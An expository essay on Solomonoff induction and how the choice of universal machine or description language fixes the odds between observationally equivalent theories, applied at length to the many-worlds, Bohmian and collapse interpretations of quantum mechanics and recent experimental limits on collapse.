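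In 1963, Hilary Putnam published an argument that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. The sequence begins with a zero. Each later digit is whichever of zero and one the prior makes less likely given the digits so far, or zero if they are equally likely. The sequence is computable because the prior is. The prior gives each digit after the first a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the whole infinite sequence is zero.

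If two approximations rule out different patterns, the condition for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem fails. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that if one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, it also gives some probability to the two polarising, so that shared evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement. Designers could require all approximations to rule out the same patterns, but that would be a substantial assumption about the world, of the kind Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid.

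Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff prediction must choose between priors that guarantee convergence but that no machine can compute, and computable approximations that lack the guarantee. They could reply that the system's real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting probabilities, but Neth doubts that a physical system can have a prior it can't compute. His argument means that designers of a system that has to be computable, such as the Scientist AI, can't assume convergence just because the ideal version has it, though it doesn't show that two well-designed approximations would disagree in practice.

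### Beliefs that prevent their own test

Convergence can also fail when a system chooses its own observations. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that applies a Solomonoff-style prior to its environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that an unlucky or malicious choice of universal machine can ruin AIXI's behaviour.

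Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, however foolish. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Half of the prior weight goes to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, which they call going to hell. Ordinary environments get a combined weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the agent considers hell 100 times as probable as normal consequences, so its expected reward from any deviation is less than 0.01. It therefore follows the policy whenever the expected reward for doing so is more than 0.01.

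Evidence doesn't correct this belief while the agent obeys, because the threatening environment then produces each observation with the same probability as the ordinary mixture, so the odds remain at 100 to 1. A single disobedient action would distinguish the two hypotheses, so they are not strictly observationally equivalent. But the agent never disobeys, because the prior makes disobedience look disastrous. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each digit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it gets only a third of the digits right, which is worse than guessing at random. This doesn't happen if the agent cares only about its next reward, because a threat about the distant future then has no effect.

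Their "indifference prior" applies to an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps, m. Every program for the machine begins with a key of m bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action at each step where the key contains a 1. All the keys have the same length, and so the same weight. Averaged over the keys, the agent's actions don't affect what it expects to observe, so every policy counts as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis, adds a third bad prior, which stops a version of AIXI with limited computing resources from acting at all.

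Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, and calculate how long the programs that translate between them and ordinary machines need to be. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. In the other direction, the translation program has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it can be fairly short if the policy is simple. Requiring short translation programs would exclude some bad priors but not necessarily all of them, and would still need a reference machine to measure the programs against.

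Leike and Hutter discuss extra exploration as a remedy. An agent called BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, sometimes acts in order to learn, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal machine is used. To achieve this, it has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Such an agent would eventually disobey and find out whether the threat of hell was real. But no amount of exploration would help it decide between T(0) and T(v).

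## Attempts to single out one description language

These reversals would not matter if there were a good reason to measure every theory in one particular language. Andrei Kolmogorov, who developed the idea of description length independently of Solomonoff, doubted in 1965 that anyone could choose a language non-arbitrarily, but he thought the lengths given by reasonable languages might differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) quote the remark in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* A few hundred bits is a small fraction of the shortest description of *War and Peace*, Kolmogorov's own example, but a difference of that size greatly changes the odds between two theories.

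Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff induction* that the choice of description language is still widely seen as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory. People have proposed at least six ways to choose one. Several work well for prediction, but none determines the odds between theories that make identical predictions.

### The smallest machine

The obvious choice is the simplest universal machine. Leonid Levin designed one that he expected to agree with other natural choices to within a few hundred bits, perhaps several tens. John Tromp later used combinatory logic, a programming language with very few basic operations, in which a universal program takes 425 bits. Description lengths differ much more between everyday programming languages. Bauwens and colleagues recall that an early interpreter for Pascal took several kilobytes, which suggests translation constants of 10,000 to 100,000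 bits.

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls identifying natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. He suggests listing desirable properties and looking for machines that have all of them. But extra requirements don't always narrow the choice of length measure. Solomonoff required a universal machine to run any other machine's programs once a fixed prefix is added, while Kolmogorov required only that its descriptions be at most a constant longer than any other machine's. Bauwens and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's requirement excludes some machines but no measure of length, because for every machine that meets Kolmogorov's requirement, there is one that meets both and assigns each string the same description length as the first machine does.

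Muhlstein argues in Theorem 5 that no language is privileged. Suppose we judge a language by the length of the program needed to run it in a default language. The default comes out simplest because it alone needs no translation program. Any language could be the default, so every language is simplest by its own standard, and this standard can't select one. We could instead count the parts of a machine, such as the states and symbols of a Turing machine, but comparing that count with the number of bits in Tromp's program requires a further convention.

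Perhaps people could agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect everyone else to. Anyone who preferred another language could add an interpreter for it. If several machines are already in common use, the reference machine can contain an interpreter for each, selected by a short codeword.

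Building several languages into one machine, each with its own codeword, keeps the constants in theorems about prediction small, but the codewords can decide the odds between equivalent theories. Suppose that A takes 100 bits in the first language and 104 in the second, while B takes 104 and 100. If the codeword for the first language has one bit and the codeword for the second has two, the shortest description of A takes 101 bits and that of B takes 102. A is then twice as probable as B because of how someone assigned the codewords. Agreement between the two laboratories would make their machines give the same answer about absolute rest, but it would not give anyone a reason to believe that answer.

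The candidate machines would also have to give very similar lengths before the choice between them stopped mattering. If the lengths measured on two machines can differ by 20 bits, which is about as good as Levin hoped for, the odds between two theories can still differ by a factor of about a trillion. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that guarantees about average prediction error keep their form when the machine changes, although their constants may be large.

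Even a perfectly natural machine would not fix the prior by itself, because the prior also depends on the random source of the machine's programs. Solomonoff's prior is the probability that a machine produces a given output when fair coin tosses generate its program. With a biased coin, two programs of the same length could have different probabilities. Sterkenburg explains that biased coins, and many other random sources, yield exactly the same class of priors as fair ones once all universal machines are allowed. Someone who wants a unique prior therefore has to justify the fair coin as well as the machine.

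### Averaging over machines

Muhlstein's symmetry argument does not account for how much harder translation can be in one direction than in the other. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to use this asymmetry to identify the natural machines.

He begins with an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million random bits. The string almost certainly has no short description, so its probability on the ordinary machine is about 2^−1,000,000. A rigged machine can reserve the one-bit program 0 for this string, which raises the string's probability to at least one half. The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to emulate the rigged one.

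Müller suggests that unnatural machines are hard to emulate, so a machine should get more weight if other machines, especially heavily weighted ones, emulate it easily. A random walk can make this apparently circular definition precise. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads one bit of input. From then on, that machine behaves like some other machine whose program is the rest of the input. If only one value of the bit leads to a universal machine, the walk follows that one, and if both do, it follows one at random. The walk then continues from the new machine. If in the long run it spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would form a stationary distribution and could serve as weights that nobody had chosen.

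Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. He constructs an endless sequence of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on. M1 reads one bit, M2 reads two, M3 reads three. If all the bits that a machine reads are zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Any other combination turns it into the next machine in the sequence. The chance of leaving the sequence is therefore 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2, 1/8 at M3, and so on, and the chance of never leaving it is

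1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

A walk that reaches M1 has at least this chance of never coming back. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, it eventually leaves each machine for good, and the long-run share of time it spends at each one is zero.

Some smaller sets of machines do have stationary distributions. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one fixed universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its program, but somebody has to choose that string and that machine. Müller also shows that no such set can be the uniquely natural one. Renaming the outputs of all the machines in such a set by a computable rule doesn't change how they emulate each other, so the renamed set also has a stationary distribution, in which each new output has the probability of the output it replaced.

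The renaming could swap the statements of the equivalent theories T(0) and T(v). If the set already contains the renamed version of each of its machines, the two theories are equally probable. If it doesn't, the renamed set is just as good a candidate and reverses their odds. So ease of emulation gives no reason to prefer either theory.

Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too, because physical objects can be matched with strings in many ways. A physicist describing a box of gas can list the particles' positions or their velocities first, and switching formats just renames the strings. The theorems cover only the emulation method, so Müller argues for this broader conclusion but does not prove it. His argument would not apply if there were a good reason to prefer one format.

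*Realism about the external world* (2026) discusses an approach that avoids choosing a description language by keeping only the predictions that hold for every universal machine. For example, after a long enough run of ones, every such machine gives a probability close to 1 that the next digit is a one. This approach does not determine the odds between A and B, because for any such pair some machine reverses them.

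### Nature's own divisions

The world itself might give us a reason to prefer one description language. In his 1983 paper *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are natural, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another. Mass and electric charge are plausible examples, while being grue is not. Lewis took the laws of nature to be the best combination of simplicity and information about the world, and he measured simplicity in a language whose basic predicates stand for natural properties. If any predicate were allowed, even the most complex theory could be stated simply. We could define "F" to apply to all things if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false, and then state the theory as "everything is F". Ted Sider's *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) extends the idea of naturalness from predicates to logical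 vocabulary such as "there is".

Lewis's proposal handles Goodman's example well. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" only if "grue" is a basic word, and Lewis can reply that it shouldn't be, because it doesn't stand for a natural property.

The proposal can even rank theories that differ only in absolute velocity. If Newton was right about absolute space, absolute velocity is a real quantity and zero is a special value. Velocity relative to a distant star is less natural, because nothing singles out that star. The right language would then record absolute velocities directly, and T(0) would be shorter than T(v) by the number of bits needed to specify v.

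Sider's advice for finding out which predicates are natural is roughly to trust the vocabulary of our most successful theories. This is reasonable when different vocabularies lead to different predictions, since people who describe emeralds as grue will make mistakes that other people don't. It doesn't help with absolute velocity, because Newton's laws work just as well if there is no absolute rest, only relative velocities and accelerations. If there is no absolute rest, a language of natural predicates has no term for absolute velocity and can't state T(0) or T(v). We would therefore need to know whether absolute space exists before we knew which language to use for comparing theories about it.

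The problem is worse when each theory has its own basic vocabulary. In the usual version of Newtonian gravity, a force pulls bodies together in flat space. In a version that the mathematician Élie Cartan developed in the 1920s, there is no such force, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths through a curved spacetime. The two versions predict the same motions. If the usual version is true, gravitational force is presumably a natural property, and if Cartan's is true, curvature is. Anyone who knew which of these was natural would know which theory to believe without comparing their lengths.

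### Existing science as background

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's method differently. They accept that the choice of machine matters for short sequences of data, but argue that a system could start with background knowledge, in the extreme case all of existing science. Any new data would then come at the end of a very long sequence, and the choice of machine would hardly affect the system's next prediction.

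One of their examples shows how much background information can help. A sequence repeats a picture forever, and the picture takes about a million bits to describe. At first, the theoretical limit on the system's total prediction error is also about a million. After the system has seen the picture once, the limit on its future error is very small, because "repeat that picture" fully describes the rest of the sequence.

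This is convincing as a claim about prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to include background knowledge. The system can treat it as earlier observations, or use it as an extra input when measuring the length of each theory, so that a theory's description can refer to anything in it. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory, but the methods give very different results for observationally equivalent theories. If the background counts as observations, A and B give it the same probability, so their odds remain the same as on the original machine. If the background is an extra input, the odds can change a great deal, because whichever theory shares more of science's present vocabulary gets a shorter description.

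Suppose A and B each take 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, and existing textbooks explain concepts that make up 900 bits of A but only 600 bits of B. With the textbooks as an input, A takes 100 bits and B takes 400, if we ignore the few bits needed to point to the right pages. This 300-bit difference changes the odds from 1:1 to 2^300:1 (about 10^90:1) in favour of A, although no experiment has favoured either theory.

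Many scientific terms have survived because they helped people make accurate predictions. That is a reason to prefer them to terms that lead to worse predictions, but not a reason to prefer A's terms to B's, which lead to the same predictions. If scientists had developed B's concepts first, the same calculation would favour B. Which theory comes first can be an accident, as it partly was with the rival versions of quantum mechanics.

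### Natural language

The Scientist AI's theories can be written in ordinary language, along with mathematics and code. There is a good case for measuring them in a human language. Muhlstein describes evolution, culture and science as one long learning process in which each generation starts with what earlier ones found out. Human ideas of what is simple are a product of this process, so they should fit the world fairly well. For example, "green" is a common English word, while "grue" is used only in philosophy.

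Language models can also be used to count the bits. If a model assigns a piece of text probability p, an efficient code based on the model needs about −log2 p bits for it. A word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Bauwens and colleagues suggest a similar approach to deciding when a coincidence is too striking to be due to chance. They point out that people would first have to agree on one of the many competing models and on its training data.

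If theories A and B make identical predictions, their ranking could depend entirely on which language model measures their length. Suppose their statements differ in a single phrase. One model gives A's phrase a probability of 1/8 and B's phrase 1/128, so A is 4 bits shorter and the odds are 16 to 1 in its favour. Another model, trained on a different selection of books, might reverse the two probabilities and give odds of 16 to 1 for B. These probabilities measure how often people write certain phrases, not how often they believe them. A language model can encode "The Earth is flat" in few bits even though many of the people who write it are denying it. Evidence soon outweighs the flat Earth's short description, but it can't correct the ranking of A and B because they make the same predictions.

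People also keep inventing abbreviations. If physicists gave B a one-word name and used it often, that word could replace the full statement of B. This would have the same effect as reserving a codeword for a favoured theory, though nobody would have intended it to change the odds. The designers could require every theory to be spelled out in full, but they would then have to decide which words may be used without a definition.

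Ordinary sentences also rarely contain enough detail to yield predictions. "A witch did it" is only four words long, but it gives no probabilities until someone specifies what witches can do and what they tend to want. The reader supplies most of the theory, so the sentence's length is a poor guide to the length of the complete theory.

### Learning the language from its success elsewhere

A Bayesian can assign probabilities to several languages instead of choosing one at the start, then raise the probability of those in which true theories turn out to be short. Suppose two candidate languages start with equal probability. Theories A and B make identical predictions, while theory T and its rival belong to another field and make predictions that differ from each other.

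| | Length in language 1 | Length in language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 14 bits |
| B | 14 bits | 10 bits |
| T | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| T's rival | 30 bits | 20 bits |

At first the odds of A to B are 1 to 1, because the two languages favour different theories by the same amount. Experiments then establish that T is true. Language 1 gave T a prior weight of 2^−20 and language 2 gave it only 2^−30, so language 1 is now 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as language 2. The new odds of A to B are

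(1,024 × 2^−10 + 2^−14) / (1,024 × 2^−14 + 2^−10) = 16,385 / 1,040 ≈ 15.8

Further successes for language 1 would bring the odds closer to 16 to 1 but never past that, because those are the odds when language 1 has all the weight.

The change in the odds between A and B is another case of indirect learning, as the odds between complete theories covering both fields show. Before any experiment, the odds of "A and T" to "B and T" were already 15.8 to 1, and the odds of "A and T's rival" to "B and T's rival" were 1 to 15.8. Neither figure ever changes. The experiments only eliminated the two combinations that contain T's rival. The prior linked A with T from the beginning because somebody chose these two languages and gave them equal weight.

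The link disappears if the list also includes, for each of the two languages, a version that swaps the statements of A and B but is otherwise identical, and all four languages start with the same weight. The altered version of language 1 also describes T in 20 bits, so the success of T supports it and the original equally. The odds of A to B then stay at 1 to 1, however many theories in other fields are confirmed. If each altered version instead starts with a sixteenth of the weight of its original, the odds approach about 8 to 1.

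Giving the altered languages almost no weight because they seem contrived faces two problems. By Muhlstein's symmetry argument, someone who had grown up with an altered language could call the original contrived. Two languages can also rank equivalent theories differently without either looking contrived, as when one code records the absolute velocity of the solar system and another records that of a distant star.

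One way to avoid drawing up a list of languages is to include every language. Young studies this approach in the August 2026 paper on hierarchical Solomonoff induction, a method that starts with weights on all universal machines and updates them on data. Averaging over machines yields the prior of some universal machine, and Young also proves the converse, that the prior of every universal machine is an average of this kind. His proof puts nearly all the weight on one machine, spreads the rest over the others, and adjusts the main machine to cancel their effect. An average over all machines can therefore amount to little more than the choice of one. This remains true if the average also includes machines that aren't universal, as long as no universal machine is missing.

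The method's guarantee for prediction is much like that of ordinary Solomonoff induction. Its excess loss on a set of data is less than −log2 w bits, where w is the starting weight of the machine that generated the data. If w is 1/1,024, the excess is less than 10 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per sequence over 1,000 sequences. Updating on the data has the same effect as switching to a universal machine that predicts such data better.

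The method still depends on the starting weights it gives the languages. Data gradually reduce this dependence for predictions, but not for the odds between theories A and B, because every language has a counterpart that swaps the two theories and predicts all the same data. Data therefore never change a language's weight relative to its counterpart's.

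## Interpretations of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is the most discussed real example of rival theories that make the same predictions. Physicists agree on how to calculate with it but not on what happens during a measurement, and several accounts seem to fit the experiments equally well. Some people think a simplicity prior settles the dispute in favour of the many-worlds account. No observation could change that ranking if the accounts were observationally equivalent.

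### The measurement problem

A wavefunction describes the state of a physical system, and the Schrödinger equation determines how it changes over time. The wavefunction can be a superposition, which is a combination of several states. For example, measuring an electron's spin along a vertical axis always gives either up or down, but before the measurement the wavefunction may combine both. Each state in the combination has a number called an amplitude. By the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, so if up and down have equal amplitudes, each has a probability of 1/2.

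A problem arises when we apply the Schrödinger equation to the measuring device too. Suppose the device's pointer moves left for spin up and right for spin down. If the electron is in a combination of up and down, the equation implies that the pointer ends up in a combination of left and right, which nobody has ever seen. Textbooks usually add that a measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to a single result, as in the Copenhagen interpretation, but they don't define exactly which physical processes count as measurements.

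Laudisa (2022), in *The Information-Theoretic View of Quantum Mechanics and the Measurement Problem(s)*, states the measurement problem as three claims that can't all be true: the wavefunction describes a system completely, it always follows the Schrödinger equation, and every measurement has one definite result. The three best-known answers each reject a different claim.

In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, from 1957, a measurement has more than one result. The observer becomes part of the superposition, with one version seeing the pointer on the left and another seeing it on the right. The pointer also affects the surrounding air and light, and the two parts of the wavefunction then almost entirely stop influencing each other. This process is called decoherence, and the separated parts are called branches, or worlds.

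In the theory David Bohm published in 1952, which develops earlier work by Louis de Broglie, the wavefunction is an incomplete description because particles also have definite positions at all times. A guidance equation determines their velocities from the wavefunction, which never collapses. After the measurement, the wavefunction still has a left part and a right part, but the pointer's particles are in only one of them.

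Collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation. In the version that Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber (GRW) proposed in 1986, each particle suddenly becomes localized at random times, at an average rate of about 10^−16 per second, or once in roughly 300 million years. A pointer with 10^23 particles would undergo about ten million of these events every second, and because its particles move together, one event is enough to put the whole pointer on the left or on the right. A later version, continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), replaces the sudden jumps with constant random noise.

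### What a program for each theory contains

We can compare the lengths of these theories by imagining a program for each that outputs one observer's data, such as a list of pointer readings. All three programs need the starting wavefunction, the Schrödinger equation in some form, and a way to find the observer's records in the physical state they compute, but the rest of the code differs.

| | Additional rules | Source of the particular results | Where the program finds the records |
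|---|---|---|---|
| Many worlds | A rule that divides the wavefunction into branches and weights them | A label for one branch | The part of the wavefunction in that branch |
| Bohm | The guidance equation and a probability distribution for starting positions | The particles' starting positions | The particles' later positions |
| Collapse | A random collapse process with at least two new constants | The random numbers in that process | The wavefunction after collapse |

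Many worlds needs no physical law besides the Schrödinger equation, so its supporters consider it the simplest interpretation. But a program that implements it needs additional rules to output anything an observer would recognise as data.

### Yudkowsky's argument for many worlds

A common objection to many worlds is that it violates Occam's razor by assuming a vast number of unobservable worlds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, answers it in *Decoherence is Simple* (2008). He argues that the razor should count the code needed to state a theory, not the objects the code produces, the memory it uses or the time it takes to run.

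Yudkowsky points out that people once used Occam's razor against the idea that nebulae are distant galaxies, because that idea implied so many extra stars. A rule that penalised large universes would have been wrong about this and about several other discoveries. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms, but they all obey the same few laws, so the atomic theory is not 6 × 10^23 times as complicated as a theory of one atom.

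Yudkowsky's best example involves a spaceship that travels so far away that, because the universe is expanding, no signal from it can ever reach us again. In one theory the ship continues to exist, and in another it vanishes when we lose contact. Both theories make the same predictions about anything we could observe. If Occam's razor meant preferring the theory with fewer objects, we would have to prefer the one in which the ship vanishes. Yudkowsky prefers the one in which the ship continues to exist because it needs only the ordinary laws of physics, while the other needs an additional law to make the ship vanish.

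He treats collapse the same way. Many worlds applies the Schrödinger equation to everything, including measuring devices and people. A collapse theory needs this equation plus a law that removes the unobserved branches. Many worlds would therefore be shorter when written as a program, so a simplicity prior would favour it. According to Aaronson's *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, David Deutsch, a physicist who favours many worlds, similarly compares it to Copernican astronomy.

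Yudkowsky's answer to the objection about the number of worlds is convincing. The claim that many worlds has the shorter program is less convincing, because the many-worlds program only computes the wavefunction, while the program it is compared with also produces a definite result.

### Picking out the observed branch

In the same essay, Yudkowsky describes each hypothesis as a program that reads the data so far and outputs a probability for the next bit. A program that only computes the wavefunction doesn't output this probability. Its output covers every branch, both those where the pointer went left and those where it went right, so it still needs something to connect that output with the reading a particular observer gets.

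Almost anything would look simple if we didn't count the directions needed to find it in a larger output. Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1999) that a program that computes all possible universes can be much shorter than one that computes a single universe with its particular random events. Similarly, a program that prints every possible book is shorter than most novels, but finding a given novel in its output takes directions about as long as the novel's own shortest description.

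For many worlds, the program has to identify the observer's eyes or instruments in the wavefunction, divide the wavefunction according to what they register, and choose one part with the probability given by the Born rule. It then has to repeat this for the next observation, starting from the part it chose. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *I'm still mystified by the Born rule* argues that this works because branches with different past readings hardly interfere. Another commenter thinks that virtually every specialist would give about the same answer, while the post's author considers several different theories plausible.

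*Demystifying Born's rule*, another LessWrong post, argues that Bohm's theory becomes simpler than many worlds once these directions are included, because a many-worlds program has to select a configuration from the wavefunction and follow it over time, which Bohm's guidance equation already does. The post leaves open whether some other interpretation is better still. One commenter replies that the Born rule already supplies the selection that many worlds needs, and another doubts that Bohm's theory makes it simpler to model an observer who is part of the world.

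A program that keeps one branch and discards the others at each observation is very similar to the textbook procedure of collapsing the wavefunction. The many-worlds and Copenhagen programs might even be identical, with one physicist calling the selection step bookkeeping and another calling it a physical event. They would then be equally long as predictors, and any difference in length would have to come from statements about what is real.

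### Why the random results cost the same in every version

Suppose someone measures the spin of N electrons, with up and down equally likely each time. Each of the three theories gives each of the 2^N possible records a probability of 2^−N (ignoring, for now, the small deviations that collapse theories predict). A program that outputs one particular record therefore needs N bits in addition to its rules. As Müller puts it in *Law without law* (2017), the rules of quantum mechanics are very simple but the outcomes can be arbitrarily complex.

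In the many-worlds interpretation, the N bits are needed to specify one of the 2^N equally weighted branches that the measurements produce.

In Bohm's theory, the bits describe where the particles started. Bohmian trajectories can't cross, so in an ideal symmetrical device, an electron leaves in the upper beam if it starts in the upper half of its wave, and in the lower beam otherwise. One bit per electron records which half it started in.

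In a collapse theory, the program needs one random bit for each result. A real collapse process involves many more random numbers, just as the exact starting position of a Bohmian particle contains more information than which half it is in, but these details don't affect the record. Yudkowsky compares this to a room at 22 degrees. The air molecules can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but a theory that predicts a reading of 22 degrees doesn't have to specify the arrangement, because the probabilities of all the arrangements that give that reading add up.

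If theories A and B have rules of R(A) and R(B) bits, their weights for a given record are 2^−[R(A) + N] and 2^−[R(B) + N], so

odds of A to B = 2^[R(B) − R(A)]

N cancels because each measurement adds one bit to every version, so even a million measurements don't change the odds. The result is the same if we treat the theories as probabilistic and leave the N bits out of the programs, because the record then has likelihood 2^−N under both.

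When the results are not equally likely, the program has to include the Born rule. Suppose up has a probability of 0.9 and 90 of 100 measurements come out up. A code based on the Born rule needs about 0.15 bits for each up and 3.3 bits for each down, or 47 bits in total. A many-worlds program that treated the two branches of each measurement as equally likely would need 100 bits. Omitting the Born rule might shorten the program by a few dozen bits, but encoding the results would take 53 more bits for every 100 measurements of this kind. The program would also make different predictions, so it would not be equivalent to the others.

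Only the fixed rules are left to compare, and their lengths depend on the description language. Suppose, for illustration, that the rules for dividing and weighting branches take 20 bits in one language and the Bohmian additions take 50. The odds are then about a billion to one in favour of many worlds. In a language designed for calculating trajectories, the figures might be 60 and 30 bits, which gives the same odds in favour of Bohmian mechanics. The ranking reverses as in the earlier examples, but here physicists could find both languages natural.

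One commenter on *I'm still mystified by the Born rule* suggests using physics as evidence about which universal machine to use, but recognizes a difficulty: the machine that fits best would have the laws of physics built in as a single operation. That operation could be either many worlds or Bohm's theory.

### If Bohm's theory had come first

The order in which physicists learned the rules may partly determine which ones look like additions. The philosopher of physics James Cushing argued in *Quantum Mechanics* (1994) that Bohm's theory explains the data as well as the Copenhagen interpretation does, and that the Copenhagen interpretation became dominant partly through historical accidents. It had been standard for about 25 years when Bohm published his theory. If physicists had started with particles on definite paths, they might have seen wavefunction collapse as a strange extra assumption.

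Another philosopher of physics, Arthur Fine, conjectured that if Bohm's theory had come first, some people would have used the razor "to pare away everything that is not simply quantum mechanics" (quoted in Krizek 2017, *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics*). They would have been removing the trajectories that physicists in fact used the razor to keep out. In *Whatever happened to Bohm?*, a review of Cushing's book, the physicist Euan Squires made a similar point by asking how long it would have taken people to notice that they could compare the theory with experiments without calculating any trajectories.

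Fine and Squires give reasons to doubt that Bohm's theory would still seem the simplest today if it had come first. But they don't refute Cushing's main point, because a razor that removes whatever is unnecessary for calculating results would also remove the other worlds of the many-worlds interpretation. It would leave a method for making predictions that doesn't explain what happens during a measurement.

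Krizek also found that physicists and philosophers have used Occam's razor for and against almost every interpretation. Anton Zeilinger uses it to defend the Copenhagen interpretation against both Bohm's theory and many worlds. Lev Vaidman considers many worlds more economical than Bohm's theory because it has no trajectories. Oliver Passon replies to critics of Bohm's theory that it adds an equation but removes the special assumptions about measurement. Krizek thinks that such judgments will remain a matter of taste until someone defines a measure of complexity, and that people would then argue about the measure. Description length is such a measure, and people argue about which language to use for it. If existing textbooks count as background knowledge when measuring description length, the order of discovery directly affects the odds.

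### Testing for collapse

Unlike the other two theories, collapse theories predict small deviations from ordinary quantum mechanics. Random collapses would slightly heat matter, disturb very sensitive mechanical devices, destroy some superpositions and make charged particles emit faint X-rays. In CSL, the size of these effects depends on two constants, the collapse rate λ and a distance r_C, roughly how precisely a collapse localises a particle. The usual reference value for r_C is 10^−7 metres.

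Detectors deep underground set the strictest limits because little other radiation reaches them. *Nuclear Physics Mid Term Plan at LNGS (2025)* reports that searches with germanium detectors at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy found no sign of the predicted radiation. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) reports, using data from a dark matter detector, that λ/r_C² is below 3.0 × 10^−3 per second per square metre, with 90% confidence. If r_C is 10^−7 metres, λ must be below 3 × 10^−17 per second, which is less than a third of the GRW rate.

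This would rule out the original rate if the noise that causes collapse contained all frequencies. But X-ray emission depends on extremely high frequencies, so a theory whose noise stops below them predicts no such X-rays. *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* (September 2026) lists the limits that hold even with such a cutoff, which come from a vibrating beam at very low temperatures, the LISA Pathfinder spacecraft and clouds of cold atoms. It proposes an experiment with an ultracold gas that could detect a λ of 1.8 × 10^−11 per second, roughly a tenth of the strongest of these limits. That limit is therefore around 10^−10 per second, about a million times the GRW rate.

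Other recent work tests superpositions more directly. *A High-Contrast Bragg Atom Interferometer for Testing Continuous Spontaneous Localization* (May 2026) limits λ to 1.27 × 10^−5 per second for values of r_C between 0.001 and 0.3 millimetres. This limit is much weaker, but it comes from observing interference between atomic waves. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (April 2026) proposes using two cooled, charged nanospheres to reach 1.7 × 10^−12 per second, or possibly 4 × 10^−14, which is still about 400 times the GRW rate.

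Lyre (2010), in *Why Quantum Theory is Possibly Wrong*, complains that supporters of collapse theories can escape any negative result by adjusting constants such as the noise cutoff, at least up to a point far beyond the accuracy of current instruments. But the collapse rate λ can't be reduced indefinitely, because below a certain rate, collapse would be too slow to explain why measurements have definite results. *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* excludes these low rates on theoretical grounds.

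Each adjustment also counts against the theory in Bayesian terms. Suppose a collapse theory has a prior spread evenly over ten ranges of λ, and experiments exclude nine of them. The negative results had a probability of about 1/10 under the collapse theory and about 1 under many worlds, so the odds shift by a factor of ten in favour of many worlds.

### Wallace on quantum field theory

The philosopher of physics David Wallace, who supports many worlds, rejects the usual view among philosophers that many worlds and Bohm's theory are strictly equivalent. In *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (2022), he argues that neither Bohm's theory nor any collapse theory reproduces more than a small part of the evidence for quantum mechanics. The well-developed versions of these theories describe slow particles in fixed numbers, but light, radioactivity and particle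 physics require quantum field theory, in which particles can appear and disappear.

The problem comes from how Bohm's theory handles measurement. The theory applies the Born rule only to positions. It accounts for measurements of energy, spin or anything else by describing how the result ends up in the position of a pointer, so it has to describe the measuring device as well as the thing measured. This works for slow particles because position is a precisely defined, basic quantity and differences in the positions of many particles add up to visible differences between pointers. Collapse theories rely on position in much the same way.

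Wallace knows of no quantity in a realistic field theory that can both appear in an exact basic law and match the positions of pointers on measuring devices. Some Bohmian models use particles and include random events that create or destroy them. But in field theory an electron's mass and charge depend on the energy at which each is measured, and the best description can involve different particles at different energies. Physicists describe quarks and gluons at high energies, and protons, neutrons and mesons at lower ones. If particles are only approximate, they can't appear in an exact basic law. Other Bohmian models use field values instead, but Wallace sees no reason to expect the basic field values to match pointer positions once the fields interact realistically.

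The gap affects even simple observations. The sky is blue because air molecules scatter blue light more than red, but calculating exactly how blue it should be requires a quantum theory of light. In one version of the two-slit experiment, the electrons hit a screen that flashes. Bohm's theory describes the electrons well, but not the flashes. Wallace checks six experiments from a standard undergraduate textbook and finds that the slow-particle theory might cover only one from start to finish, an early experiment on electron diffraction.

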